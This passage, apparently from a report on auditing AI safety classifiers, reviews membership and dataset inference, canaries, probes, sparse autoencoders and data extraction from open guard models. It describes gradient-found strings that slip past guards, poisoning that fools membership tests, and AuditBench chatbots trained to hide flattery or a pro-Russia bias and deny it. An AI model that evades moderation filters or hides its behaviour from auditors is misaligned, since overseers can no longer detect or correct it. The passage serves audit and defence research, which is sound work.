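Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset, mostly from research on images and tables of personal data. They called an attack reliable if at least 95% of its flags would be correct when one candidate in ten is a member. Only 16 of the 61 passed. An attack that finds 19% of members would need a false positive rate of about 0.11% to pass, which is about 45 times lower than 5%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would require testing about 2,700 non-members with no false positives.

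Some attacks avoid this problem by flagging very few examples. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) found that three attacks became less successful as the ratio of non-members to members rose to ten to one, while a fourth, called Morgan, still identified a few members with nearly 100% precision. A few reliable flags could show that a developer used a certain source. They can't show how much of it the developer used, or that the unflagged texts weren't used.

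### Candidates, scores and a reference

Membership inference can only confirm or reject texts the auditor already has, so it can't produce a list of the training data. With public weights, researchers can sometimes recover data directly. The auditor also needs to know or guess each text's label, and attacks like these two need the classifier's scores. Hughes and colleagues note that deployed systems that return coarser outputs may leak less than their own classifiers did.

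The size of the training set also matters. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable than large models that have only been pretrained on web text, because fine-tuning uses far less data and often repeats it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper ran a strong likelihood-ratio attack on pretrained models and found AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings. A guard model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples is therefore a more promising target than Perspective, with its 38 million records.

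A good reference model may be the hardest thing to get. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a public guard such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, but these define categories such as hate differently from one another and from OpenAI's endpoint. If the audited classifier confidently flags a comment containing a reclaimed slur and Llama Guard allows it, the likelihood-ratio score for the label "violating" will be high because the two models apply different rules, even if the comment was never in the training data.

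Biased labels create the same confusion. In the earlier example of two developers, developer B's annotators wrongly labelled half of the harmless comments about gay people as toxic. The classifier should be unusually confident that those comments are toxic, but it has also learned to treat other harmless comments about gay people as toxic, including new ones. In a membership test that uses a reference model trained on better labels, all of these comments would look like members.

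### Near-duplicates

People copy slogans, jokes and insults from one another, so a classifier may have learned from a close variant of the auditor's text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with news articles, which many websites republish with small changes. They fine-tuned a language model on near-duplicates of certain articles but not on the articles themselves. A test designed to have a 1% false positive rate flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as training data.

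The test went wrong because it was calibrated on articles with no near-duplicates in the training data. Its false positive rate was still low for such articles. Removing near-duplicates and retraining didn't solve the problem, because variants just below the similarity cut-off stayed in the data and still caused false positive rates above 90%.

That language model learned to predict text, whereas a safety classifier learns to predict labels. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues trained the same small model on the same news texts for both tasks, with paraphrases of each text in the training data. They tested whether they could detect when the exact text had been added too. The AUC was 1.00 for text prediction and 0.53 for classification, barely above chance. Once a classifier has learned the right label from the paraphrases, training on the original changes it very little.

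Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors who can't rule out near-duplicates report only that the model was trained on the text or something close to it. That would be enough for many audits, because a classifier trained on lightly edited HateCheck cases has a HateCheck score just as uninformative as one trained on the originals. But even this weaker conclusion was hard to reach for the classifier in their experiment, where the AUC for detecting the paraphrases was only 0.62.

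### Misleading the test

The tests can still be manipulated when close variants count as members. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) defined a member as any text that shares, for example, seven consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) with something in the training data. They then altered the training data so that the test misclassified each text, even though the text's true status hadn't changed.

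To hide a member, researchers replaced its close variant with a text that still shared a seven-token sequence with the member but gave the model little information about it. To make a non-member look like a member, they planted ten texts that affected the model much as copies would, without sharing any seven-token sequence with the non-member. A test with a reference model had an AUC of 0.647 on the normal data and 0.089 on the altered data, where it ranked members below non-members about 91% of the time.

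Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness conflict. If the planted texts imitate the intended ones perfectly, a test that beats guessing by some margin on normal data must do worse than guessing by at least that margin on altered data. In this experiment, the test with the reference model was the best of the five on normal data and the worst on altered data. Their experiments used fine-tuned language models rather than safety classifiers. But many moderation datasets consist of public posts, so anyone who posts where a developer collects data could try planting texts without the developer knowing.

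### Why a test isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To accuse a developer of using a text, the auditor has to show that the classifier would probably have behaved differently without it. Hughes and colleagues could measure their false positive rate because they knew both training sets. When the training data is secret, the auditor would have to retrain the classifier without the text, using data and methods that only the developer has.

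Auditors have also tried to estimate the rate by running the test on texts written after the classifier's release, which can't be members. But new posts mention new events and use new slang, so the classifier may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to membership. Auditors can instead compare texts from just before and just after the developer stopped collecting data. These are more alike, but the auditors then learn nothing about older texts and have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date.

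Another idea is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text also changes what appears on other web pages. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and a developer removed every Harry Potter book from its training data. The model would still score "Harry Potter" as more familiar than a rejected name such as "Leo Osborne", because reviews, news stories and fan pages use the published name. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

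### Planted canaries

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data, and the one best suited to classifiers uses canaries, which are random strings published to find out later whether a model learned from them. An auditor could generate 1,000 strings, choose one at random, put it in harmless posts on a forum and keep the other 999 private. If the forum's moderators approve the posts, a classifier trained on their decisions should give the published string a slightly lower harm score. The auditor decides in advance to check whether that string is among the ten with the lowest scores. If the classifier wasn't trained on the posts, the chance of this is at most 1%.

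This 1% false positive rate holds without a reference model or any knowledge of the training data, because the auditor made the random choice. It does assume that nobody else repeats the string. A more serious drawback is that the test may miss real use of the data. A developer might discard odd strings as spam, and a classifier trained on millions of posts may learn almost nothing from one of them. The auditor also has to plant the canaries before the developer collects the data, so the method doesn't work on an existing classifier.

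*RepoMark* (2025) tests the same idea on code. The owner of a dataset makes two slightly different versions of each file, publishes one at random and later checks which version the model handles better. If the model didn't learn from the files, the published version has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. With 20 files, it would have only about a 2% chance of winning 15 or more. The same method could work with forum posts, and an ordinary wording would look less like spam than a random string.

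Images offer more room to hide a mark. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) presents a tool that adds random colour stripes to pictures so that their owner can detect whether an image classifier was trained on them. It also tests an older method that blends other pictures into the images. That method raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.93, but the marks were easy to see, and a developer could have filtered them out. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) watermarks text and checks a model's written answers for the watermark, so it wouldn't work on a classifier that returns only scores.

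### Testing a whole dataset

Auditors often care more about whether a whole dataset was used than about any single text. Dataset inference tests this by combining many weak signals. Suppose a random member scores higher than a random non-member only 53% of the time, which is too weak a signal to judge one comment. With 1,000 comments from the suspected dataset and 1,000 comparable comments that the developer never had, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

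*EMA* (Huang, Li and Li, 2021) tested whether image classifiers had been trained on particular sets of data, using only the probabilities the classifiers returned. The method, meant to check that a hospital's model no longer retained data that patients had withdrawn, correctly distinguished sets of 800 chest X-rays used in training from sets that weren't used. However, its statistical test starts by assuming that the model used the data, so a lack of evidence against that assumption doesn't prove it, especially if the set is small.

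The comparison set is the test's weak point. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that if this set differs in style or subject from the dataset being tested, the test can report training use that never happened. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) develops a version of the test for language models that return only text, and finds that it fails when the developer used less than half of the dataset. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) also needs no probabilities, but the auditor has to fine-tune the audited model on part of the dataset and see how its answers change. That would be possible with an open guard model but not with OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

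When a set of test cases is randomly split into a public half and a private half, the private half is a nearly ideal comparison set for the public half. Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies, because other people may have quoted or adapted the public half. But if an auditor wants to know whether the public half is still a fair test, training on copies matters as much as training on the originals. Planting misleading data also defeats these tests. Before Mangaokar and colleagues altered the training data, dataset inference correctly gave a p-value of 0.007 for members and 0.952 for non-members. Afterwards it gave 0.999 for members and less than 0.001 for non-members.

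### The make-up of the data

Property inference is an attempt to estimate proportions in the training data, such as the share of texts in Hindi, without identifying any particular text. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of working out what share of a smile detector's training pictures showed women.

*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) describes a version that needs only queries. The auditor trains a model on balanced data, using the same learning method as the audited model, and compares the two models' accuracy on batches of examples from each group. If the gap in accuracy is much larger for one group than for the other, the audited model's training data were probably unbalanced. The auditor also compares pairs of balanced models in the same way to see how large a difference chance alone can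 produce.

The table shows the AUC for telling unbalanced training data from an even mix in two tasks.

| Mix of groups in the training data | Drug dosing, white and Asian patients | Income prediction, men and women |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The method detects a group that is missing or nearly missing, but it does little better than chance once the group makes up 30% of the data. It still works much better than assuming that the group with more errors had fewer examples. In the income task, models trained on 80% men were more accurate for women, so that assumption was nearly always wrong. A high miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a developer collected too few examples of hate against some group.

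Juarez and colleagues didn't test content moderation, and the method would be harder to use there. The auditor has to know the learning method and have suitable data to train comparison models. There is also no obvious balanced mix of languages or targets of hate to compare with. The test concerns how many examples of each group the developer used, not whether annotators labelled them correctly. Developers A and B had the same number of comments containing the word "gay", so estimating that number would not tell them apart.

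### The people in the data

Membership inference is useful to auditors, and for the same reasons it is useful to someone who wants to expose a person. A classifier that detects suicidal users needs realistic examples of people in crisis. Suppose an abusive husband finds a message on his wife's computer and suspects she sent it to a chatbot. If he runs a membership test and finds that the message was in a crisis classifier's training data, he learns something about where she looked for help.

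Jebreel and colleagues think such threats are weak under realistic conditions. The attacker must already have the text, most flags are wrong when few of the tested texts were in the training data, and the person can plausibly deny that the text is theirs. They also warn that protective noise can make a model less accurate, which could harm people when the model is used in medicine. Their argument is strongest for large-scale searches of public posts and less reassuring about the husband, who has only a few candidates and good reason to suspect each one. He may also act on a false positive, since he could treat a 79% chance, or even a 30% chance, as certainty.

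Hughes and colleagues defend publishing their attack because anyone with access to a service's scores could attempt it, and operators need to know about the danger to protect against it. They used only public datasets and released code for repeating the experiments, but no ready-made attack tool. An auditor can reduce the risk further by testing only canaries, their own texts, or posts whose authors have agreed to the test, and by reporting a result for the whole dataset without listing the flagged texts.

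The conflict remains even when auditors are careful, because scores that show them whether a text was in the training data also show it to everyone else who uses the same service. An operator who adds noise or rounds the scores may be protecting vulnerable people, avoiding scrutiny, or both. Publishing counts of training examples would be much less risky for the people who wrote them, provided the operator leaves out groups so small that a count could identify someone.

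## What do public weights add?

An operator can round the scores that a service returns or add noise to them, but cannot do this to a model that people have already downloaded, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The labelled examples used to train all three remain private, so auditors can use these models to test how much they can learn with full access to a model but not to its training data.

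### What the companies disclose

| | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | gpt-oss |
| Source of the texts | Prompts from an Anthropic dataset, replies from an internal Llama model | Mostly Google's Gemini, plus some Anthropic data | Not disclosed |
| Examples used for training | About 10,500 | 10,500, plus altered copies | Not disclosed |
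| Who labelled them | Meta's in-house red team | Three raters per text, by majority vote | Not disclosed |

Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard's training prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected and released, so an auditor can download those conversations and run the guard on them. The auditor still lacks the replies and labels used in training, and doesn't know which prompts Meta kept.

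*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes Google's procedure in more detail. The team started with 134,000 texts and cut them to 15,000, mostly by keeping those that an earlier Gemma model classified with low confidence. It set 4,500 aside for testing. It then copied training examples with the identity term changed, for instance to another religion, gave each copy the original's label, and had people remove bad copies. An auditor who tests ShieldGemma with counterfactual pairs therefore partly repeats a step from its training. A small gap between the scores in each pair is good for users, but it may not extend to terms that the copies left out.

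OpenAI discloses the least. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report released with the models, says that training included examples of conflicting instructions and no additional biological or cybersecurity data, but it doesn't give the number of examples or identify the labellers. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool the public models are patterned on, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts who had applied a written policy.

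### Exact scores from a fixed copy

With the weights, an auditor can test as many texts as their computer can process, without the weeks of requests that Hartmann and colleagues needed for commercial services. The downloaded file also never changes, so another auditor can repeat the test on the same model.

The auditor also sees the exact probabilities behind a verdict. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a policy, and Google turns the probabilities of those two words into a score:

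score = (P(Yes)<sup>1/T</sup> + α) / (P(Yes)<sup>1/T</sup> + P(No)<sup>1/T</sup> + 2α)

In its own tests, Google set T to 1 and α to 0. With those settings, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. Raising T to 2 raises the score to 0.41. This change doesn't affect how texts rank against each other, but a website with a threshold of 0.4 would allow this text when T is 1 and flag it when T is 2. So even an auditor who has the weights needs the website's settings to reproduce its decisions.

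The gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning before giving a label, and that reasoning can vary from run to run. An auditor can therefore run a borderline text a hundred times and count how often a model flags it.

That written reasoning is a convenient but weak clue to why a text failed. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy the developer supplied. Guard models in general are poor at pointing to the evidence for a verdict. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 18 of them to judge texts and quote the passage that justified each judgment. On prompts, the best F1 score was 91% for the judgments but only 12% for the quoted words. Disagreement about where a passage begins and ends may explain part of the shortfall, but 12% is too low for that to explain all of it.

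### Editing the policy

When a guard model takes its policy from the prompt, an auditor can add or delete one clause of that policy, rerun the model on the same texts, and count how many verdicts change.

ShieldGemma is a good candidate because Google published two versions of its hate rule in the same paper. The example prompt Google used in training forbids hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. The longer definition also covers age and veteran status. The table uses invented numbers to show what an auditor might find with 100 hateful texts about each group.

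| Policy in the prompt | Texts about a caste, flagged | Texts about veterans, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short version | 90 | 70 |
| Short version without "caste" | 86 | 70 |
| Short version plus "veteran status" | 90 | 88 |
| Short version, reworded | 89 | 71 |

The reworded version is a control, since any change to a prompt can shift a few verdicts. Deleting "caste" makes almost no difference, so something other than that word must lead the guard to flag those texts. It may have learned the rule in training, or it may treat caste as a form of ethnicity. Adding "veteran status" makes the guard flag 18 more texts, so it does apply that clause. But it also flagged 70 texts about veterans when the policy didn't mention them. If the original Gemma 2 flags only a few of those texts with the same prompt, Google's labelled examples probably taught the guard the longer definition, which would be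 indirect evidence about the annotation guidelines.

Inan and colleagues tried a cruder version with Llama Guard. On 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, the guard's area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. Inan and colleagues conclude that the model adapts well to a new policy. But a gain of only 0.01 from replacing the whole taxonomy would also be expected from a model whose output barely depends on the taxonomy. The test can't separate these explanations because it measured only whether the guard called a text unsafe, and the two policies agree about most texts. An auditor would learn more from texts that one policy forbids and the other allows.

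### Gradients

An auditor with the weights can use gradients to see which words raised a score. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it, and the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. Gradient attribution combines these rates into one value per word. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while Shapley values require running the model on many altered copies of the text.

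The method describes only the effects of tiny changes, and replacing a word is a large change. It can also fail when the classifier is very confident. If a score *s* comes from the usual S-shaped curve, the curve's slope is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A word that is entirely responsible for a score of 0.99 may therefore appear to have almost no influence. Auditors can avoid this by taking the gradient of the log-odds, which don't flatten out.

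Gradients also help auditors search for blind spots. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks that use gradients to choose which words of a text to replace. To find misses, the auditor starts with a threat that the guard flags, uses the gradient to list replacements that should lower the score, tries the most promising ones and repeats. The results are often unintelligible strings that a person would never think to test. Some also work on other models, and researchers have used strings developed on an open model against GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor could therefore use an open guard to find possible blind spots in a closed one, although testing unintelligible strings may reveal little about how the guard handles threats that real users send.

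### Is a concept present, and does the classifier use it?

When Kim, Choi and Kim rewrote prompts in other dialects, they could not be sure whether the dialect or some added slang had changed the verdict. An auditor who has the weights can look for a representation of the dialect inside the model.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes how to fit one. For each text, the auditor records the activations *x* at one layer and computes

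probability = σ(*u* · *x* + *c*)

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *u* and the constant *c* that best separate, say, texts in African American English from texts in Standard American English. The auditor selects the layer on one part of the data and measures accuracy once, on texts the probe hasn't seen. This requires labelled examples of the concept but very little computing.

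If the probe is 95% accurate, information about dialect is present at that layer. This is expected, since a language model needs such information to predict the next word. High accuracy also doesn't prove that a probe detects the intended concept, because a probe for religion may have learned to spot words like "mosque" and "church". *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites a series of papers on how far a probe's accuracy shows that a model represents a concept well. Casper and colleagues suggest that if no classifier can read a user's politics from a chatbot's activations, this is good evidence that the chatbot won't flatter users according to their politics. But *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, notes that a straight boundary doesn't always separate such properties, so an auditor would have to try more flexible probes before concluding that the information is absent.

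Guard models can also contain information that doesn't inform their verdicts. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) argues that guards rely on their last layer and don't use helpful safety information in earlier ones. In *Agent Safety From Within*, probes on internal activations identified risky behaviour by AI agents more reliably than the guards' own verdicts did.

To test whether the classifier uses a concept, the auditor removes it and sees whether the verdicts change. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction *û* in the space of activations. Subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it gives

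*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *û*)*û*

For example, if *x* is (5, 0) and *û* is (0.6, 0.8), then *x* · *û* is 3 and *x*′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in the direction of *û*. The auditor keeps the text the same, makes this change at one layer, lets the rest of the model run as usual and records the new verdict. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Change to the activations | Harmless African American English texts flagged | Harmless standard texts flagged |
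|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 12% |
| Remove the dialect direction | 15% | 12% |
| Remove an unrelated direction | 29% | 12% |

This would be strong evidence that the guard uses dialect, or something closely tied to it, when it flags harmless texts. The last row matters because any interference might change verdicts. A direction picked at random is too weak a comparison, since the model may hardly use it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), a study of fine-tuned chatbots, instead used the difference between activations at two random places in ordinary chat texts, which probably lies in a direction the model does use. The guard may still use dialect even if removing the dialect direction changes nothing, because the same information can exist in other directions or return in a later layer.

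### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and interventions require the auditor to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts. It is a second model that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature strengths

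If the squared error is 0.8, the feature strengths add up to 5 and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.8 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. The second term keeps most features at zero for any given text. Ideally, a person can name what each remaining feature represents. To do so, the auditor reads the texts on which the feature is strongest. In a guard model, this might reveal a feature for slurs in quotation marks that the auditor hadn't thought to test. The paper applies the method to classifiers that detect AI-written text, not to safety classifiers.

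Training a sparse autoencoder takes many activations, so auditors often use a published one. An autoencoder trained on the original language model may fit the guard built from that model less well.

Features, like probes, can predict a model's decision without causing it. *The Culture Within* (2026) studied whether language models would follow or resist a stated norm that didn't fit the country in question. A Qwen model was the only one in which a few features captured most of the decision. The researchers changed those features on 200 examples, with a random feature as a control, and found that the features predicted the response much better than they controlled it. An auditor who tested only prediction would have mistaken the features for the cause of the decision.

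### Traces of the fine-tuning data

All of these methods examine what the classifier does with a text. Others use the weights to learn about the training data, and two of them start from the difference between the classifier and the model it was built from. That original model is usually available because developers typically build guard classifiers by fine-tuning open language models, according to *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). An auditor can't use this approach if the original model is private.

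Minder and colleagues compare the two models' activations on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. They subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences at each position.
3. They insert the average difference into a prompt designed to make the model name what the activation represents, and read the words it predicts.
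4. They add an amplified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. Step 3 produced words such as "culinary", and step 4 made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents found the details harder. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

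The 33 models were unusually easy targets because each was trained on data with one narrow theme. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. When the researchers mixed one unrelated text into the narrow data for every original text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject.

Minder and colleagues did not test a safety classifier. A safety classifier's training data is broader than their narrow sets but narrower than ordinary chat data, because it covers several kinds of harm but repeats the same instructions in every example. The strongest trace might therefore show only that the model judges whether texts are safe, which the auditor already knows. The method would be more useful if a company fine-tuned a public classifier on its own data and released the result, because the difference between the two models might reveal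 the subject of the new data.

### Finding substitute data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Training on a text pushes the weights in a particular direction, so an auditor with both sets of weights can look for texts that would push the original model towards the fine-tuned one.

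SELECT starts with a large collection of public texts. The fine-tuned model labels each one, and SELECT calculates how training on each labelled text would change the original model's last layer. It then picks texts one at a time so that their combined change points from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. Picking the texts that individually best matched this direction worked badly, probably because those texts were too similar to one another.

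The researchers tried SELECT on topic and sentiment classifiers, but not on safety classifiers. For each task, they picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new classifier on them. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier's task | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 passages from SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article, 4 classes | 66% | 80% | 88% |
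| Type of encyclopedia entry, 14 classes | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Positive or negative film review | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The passages are useful substitutes for the real training data but barely resemble it. On a measure of the distance between two sets of texts, the passages chosen for the news task scored 1.07, while random passages scored 1.11. Even a set drawn entirely from the real training data scored 0.685. An auditor who read the chosen passages would learn little about which articles the developer had used. The film review task is the closest to moderation because it involves opinions, and there the passages closed only about a third of the gap between random and real data.

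SELECT might do better if the pool contained the real training data. Accuracy and similarity both rose as the researchers added more of that data to the pool, and they suggest that someone could locate leaked data this way. However, a random selection from such a pool would also contain more of the real data. The relevant test for an audit would be to mix HateCheck and several public hate speech datasets into a pool and see whether SELECT picks unusually many texts from one of them.

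Even then, the classifier itself assigns the labels in the result. SELECT could suggest that a developer used a certain comment in training, but it could not show whether an annotator had labelled that comment correctly.

### Getting a model to recite

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompt a chat model with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn starts, and developers usually introduce these markers only after the model has learned from general web text. When an auditor enters the marker alone, the model continues with something a user might say, which often closely resembles a conversation from its later training.

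Barbero and colleagues needed models with public training data to check their results. They generated a million texts with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the 939,000 examples used in one stage of its training, and compared each text with its nearest match in that set. They estimate that comparing characters misses at least nine tenths of the training data that someone can extract. For example, one generated maths problem had the same question, answer and working as a training example but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.70 for matching characters and 0.99 for similar meaning.

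The extracted texts were good enough to train another model. A smaller OLMo model trained on about 930,000 of them came close to the original on most tests, scoring 60.5% on a broad knowledge exam compared with the original's 61.2%. It did much worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50.3% compared with 66.2%.

Barbero and colleagues did not try this on a guard model, and the result is hard to predict. It may recover less, because a guard is trained to produce a verdict and may never have to predict the text it judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on an exact text left far less trace in a classifier than in a text predictor. But Barbero and colleagues also recovered maths questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was rewarded in training for correct answers and not for reproducing the questions.

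Llama Guard would be a good first model to test, since an auditor could compare its output with the Anthropic conversations that supplied its training prompts. With most other guards, the auditor would have no training set for comparison and couldn't tell a memorized example from a made-up one. Memorized text could also include something a real person wrote in a crisis, which is a reason not to publish the raw output.

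### Do auditors with weights find more?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Besides the problem of choosing inputs, they point out that explanations based only on inputs and outputs often misidentify causes. An auditor without the weights also can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system, and so can offer little advice on how to fix a problem. The paper is a review, not an experiment. It shows that weights allow more kinds of test, but not that auditors who have them find more problems.

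Later experiments had mixed results. In the study by Minder and colleagues, access to activations more than doubled the success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *AuditBench*, a broader comparison. They trained 56 chatbots to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each chatbot and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

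With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts helped most, and the best raised the rate to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest chatbots, but lowered the average by nearly four points on the chatbots with the strongest training against confession. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, although they helped the agent find one chatbot's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. Sheshadri and colleagues found that misleading output from some tools distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. They expect the tools' setup to matter less as agents improve.

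The two studies are compatible. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't include activation differences among their tools, and many of their chatbots had also learned from ordinary conversations, which tends to hide the traces that Minder and colleagues used.

The success of black-box tools in *AuditBench* is also an argument for public weights. One of the three winning tools removed the chat markers, one made the chatbot write the user's message, and one fixed the first words of its reply. Someone who has downloaded a model can do all three without examining its activations, but commercial services often don't allow such control over the input. Barbero and colleagues note that their attack doesn't directly apply to closed models, which enforce their own markers.

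None of these experiments involved a safety classifier, where the hidden behaviour would be an unwritten rule about what to flag. Future experiments could adapt a design from medicine. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in clinical prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra look for them using only queries, without knowing which models were flawed. The agent also audited two of the models with access to their weights, but neither had a planted flaw, so those audits can reveal false alarms but can't show whether weights help find real problems. A test of safety classifiers could plant a rule such as "flag any mention of a mosque" in half of them, and give some auditors the weights and others only the scores.

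### The labels and the deployed system

Even a complete understanding of the weights would leave some questions about the training data unanswered. An intervention might show that the classifiers of developers A and B in the earlier example both react strongly to the word "gay", but not which developer had collected too many insults and which had wrong labels. Casper and colleagues list which tests each kind of access permits, and in their scheme full access to the weights doesn't let an auditor evaluate the data or the development methods. That requires what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, training data and internal test results.

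The public model may also differ from the one that judges people's messages. On OpenAI's internal test, which counts an answer as correct only if the model is right about every policy supplied, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. On an older public test set, the two scored about the same. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to review. If those classifiers miss a message, Safety Reasoner doesn't review it, and experiments on the public weights would not reveal the miss.

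Other companies can change a public guard before they use it. Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training examples in ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, to match a Llama 2 model trained on all of them. Inan and colleagues present this as an advantage for developers, who can adapt the guard to their own rules with little data. But a website can also truthfully say it uses Llama Guard while running a version with different weights, trained on examples that only the website has.

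## Does an audit stay valid, and can the operator distort it?

A downloaded guard model stays the same, but the operator of a commercial service can replace the classifier behind it without telling anyone. An audit of such a service covers only the version tested and the answers the auditor received. Ordinary users may get different answers, even if the operator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### The same texts, scored again

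RealToxicityPrompts is a public collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Its creators scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored them with Perspective in February 2023. At a cut-off of 0.5, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% decrease, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

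Many of the changes were improvements. The older version scored a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87, and the newer one scored it at 0.01. The score for a question about developing an "IoT product" (an internet-connected device) fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose sharply for some sentences with swear words inside longer words. A 2020 audit report that Perspective penalised foreign names could have been accurate when it was written but misleading three years later.

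The update also affected comparisons between other systems. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to score what each model wrote. It scored new models as they were added and kept the old scores for the rest, so it was comparing results from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

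OpenAI's moderation endpoint could cause the same problem. Developers normally request a model called "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind this name may change. OpenAI warns that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, so policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. A forum that deletes comments scoring above 0.7 could start deleting more or fewer comments without changing its settings.

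### A fixed panel of texts

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the benchmark should rescore all the earlier models too. An auditor can monitor a classifier in much the same way:

1. Choose a few hundred texts and keep them fixed. They should include clear violations, harmless texts, examples of the audit's main findings and some texts that score close to the cut-off.
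2. Score the whole panel several times on the first day, to learn how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
3. Score it again on a schedule, and also just before and just after any large audit.
4. Test whether the new scores differ from the old ones by more than the usual variation.
5. Record each score with the date, the exact text, the settings and any model name the service returned. After a change, repeat the audit before relying on its earlier findings.

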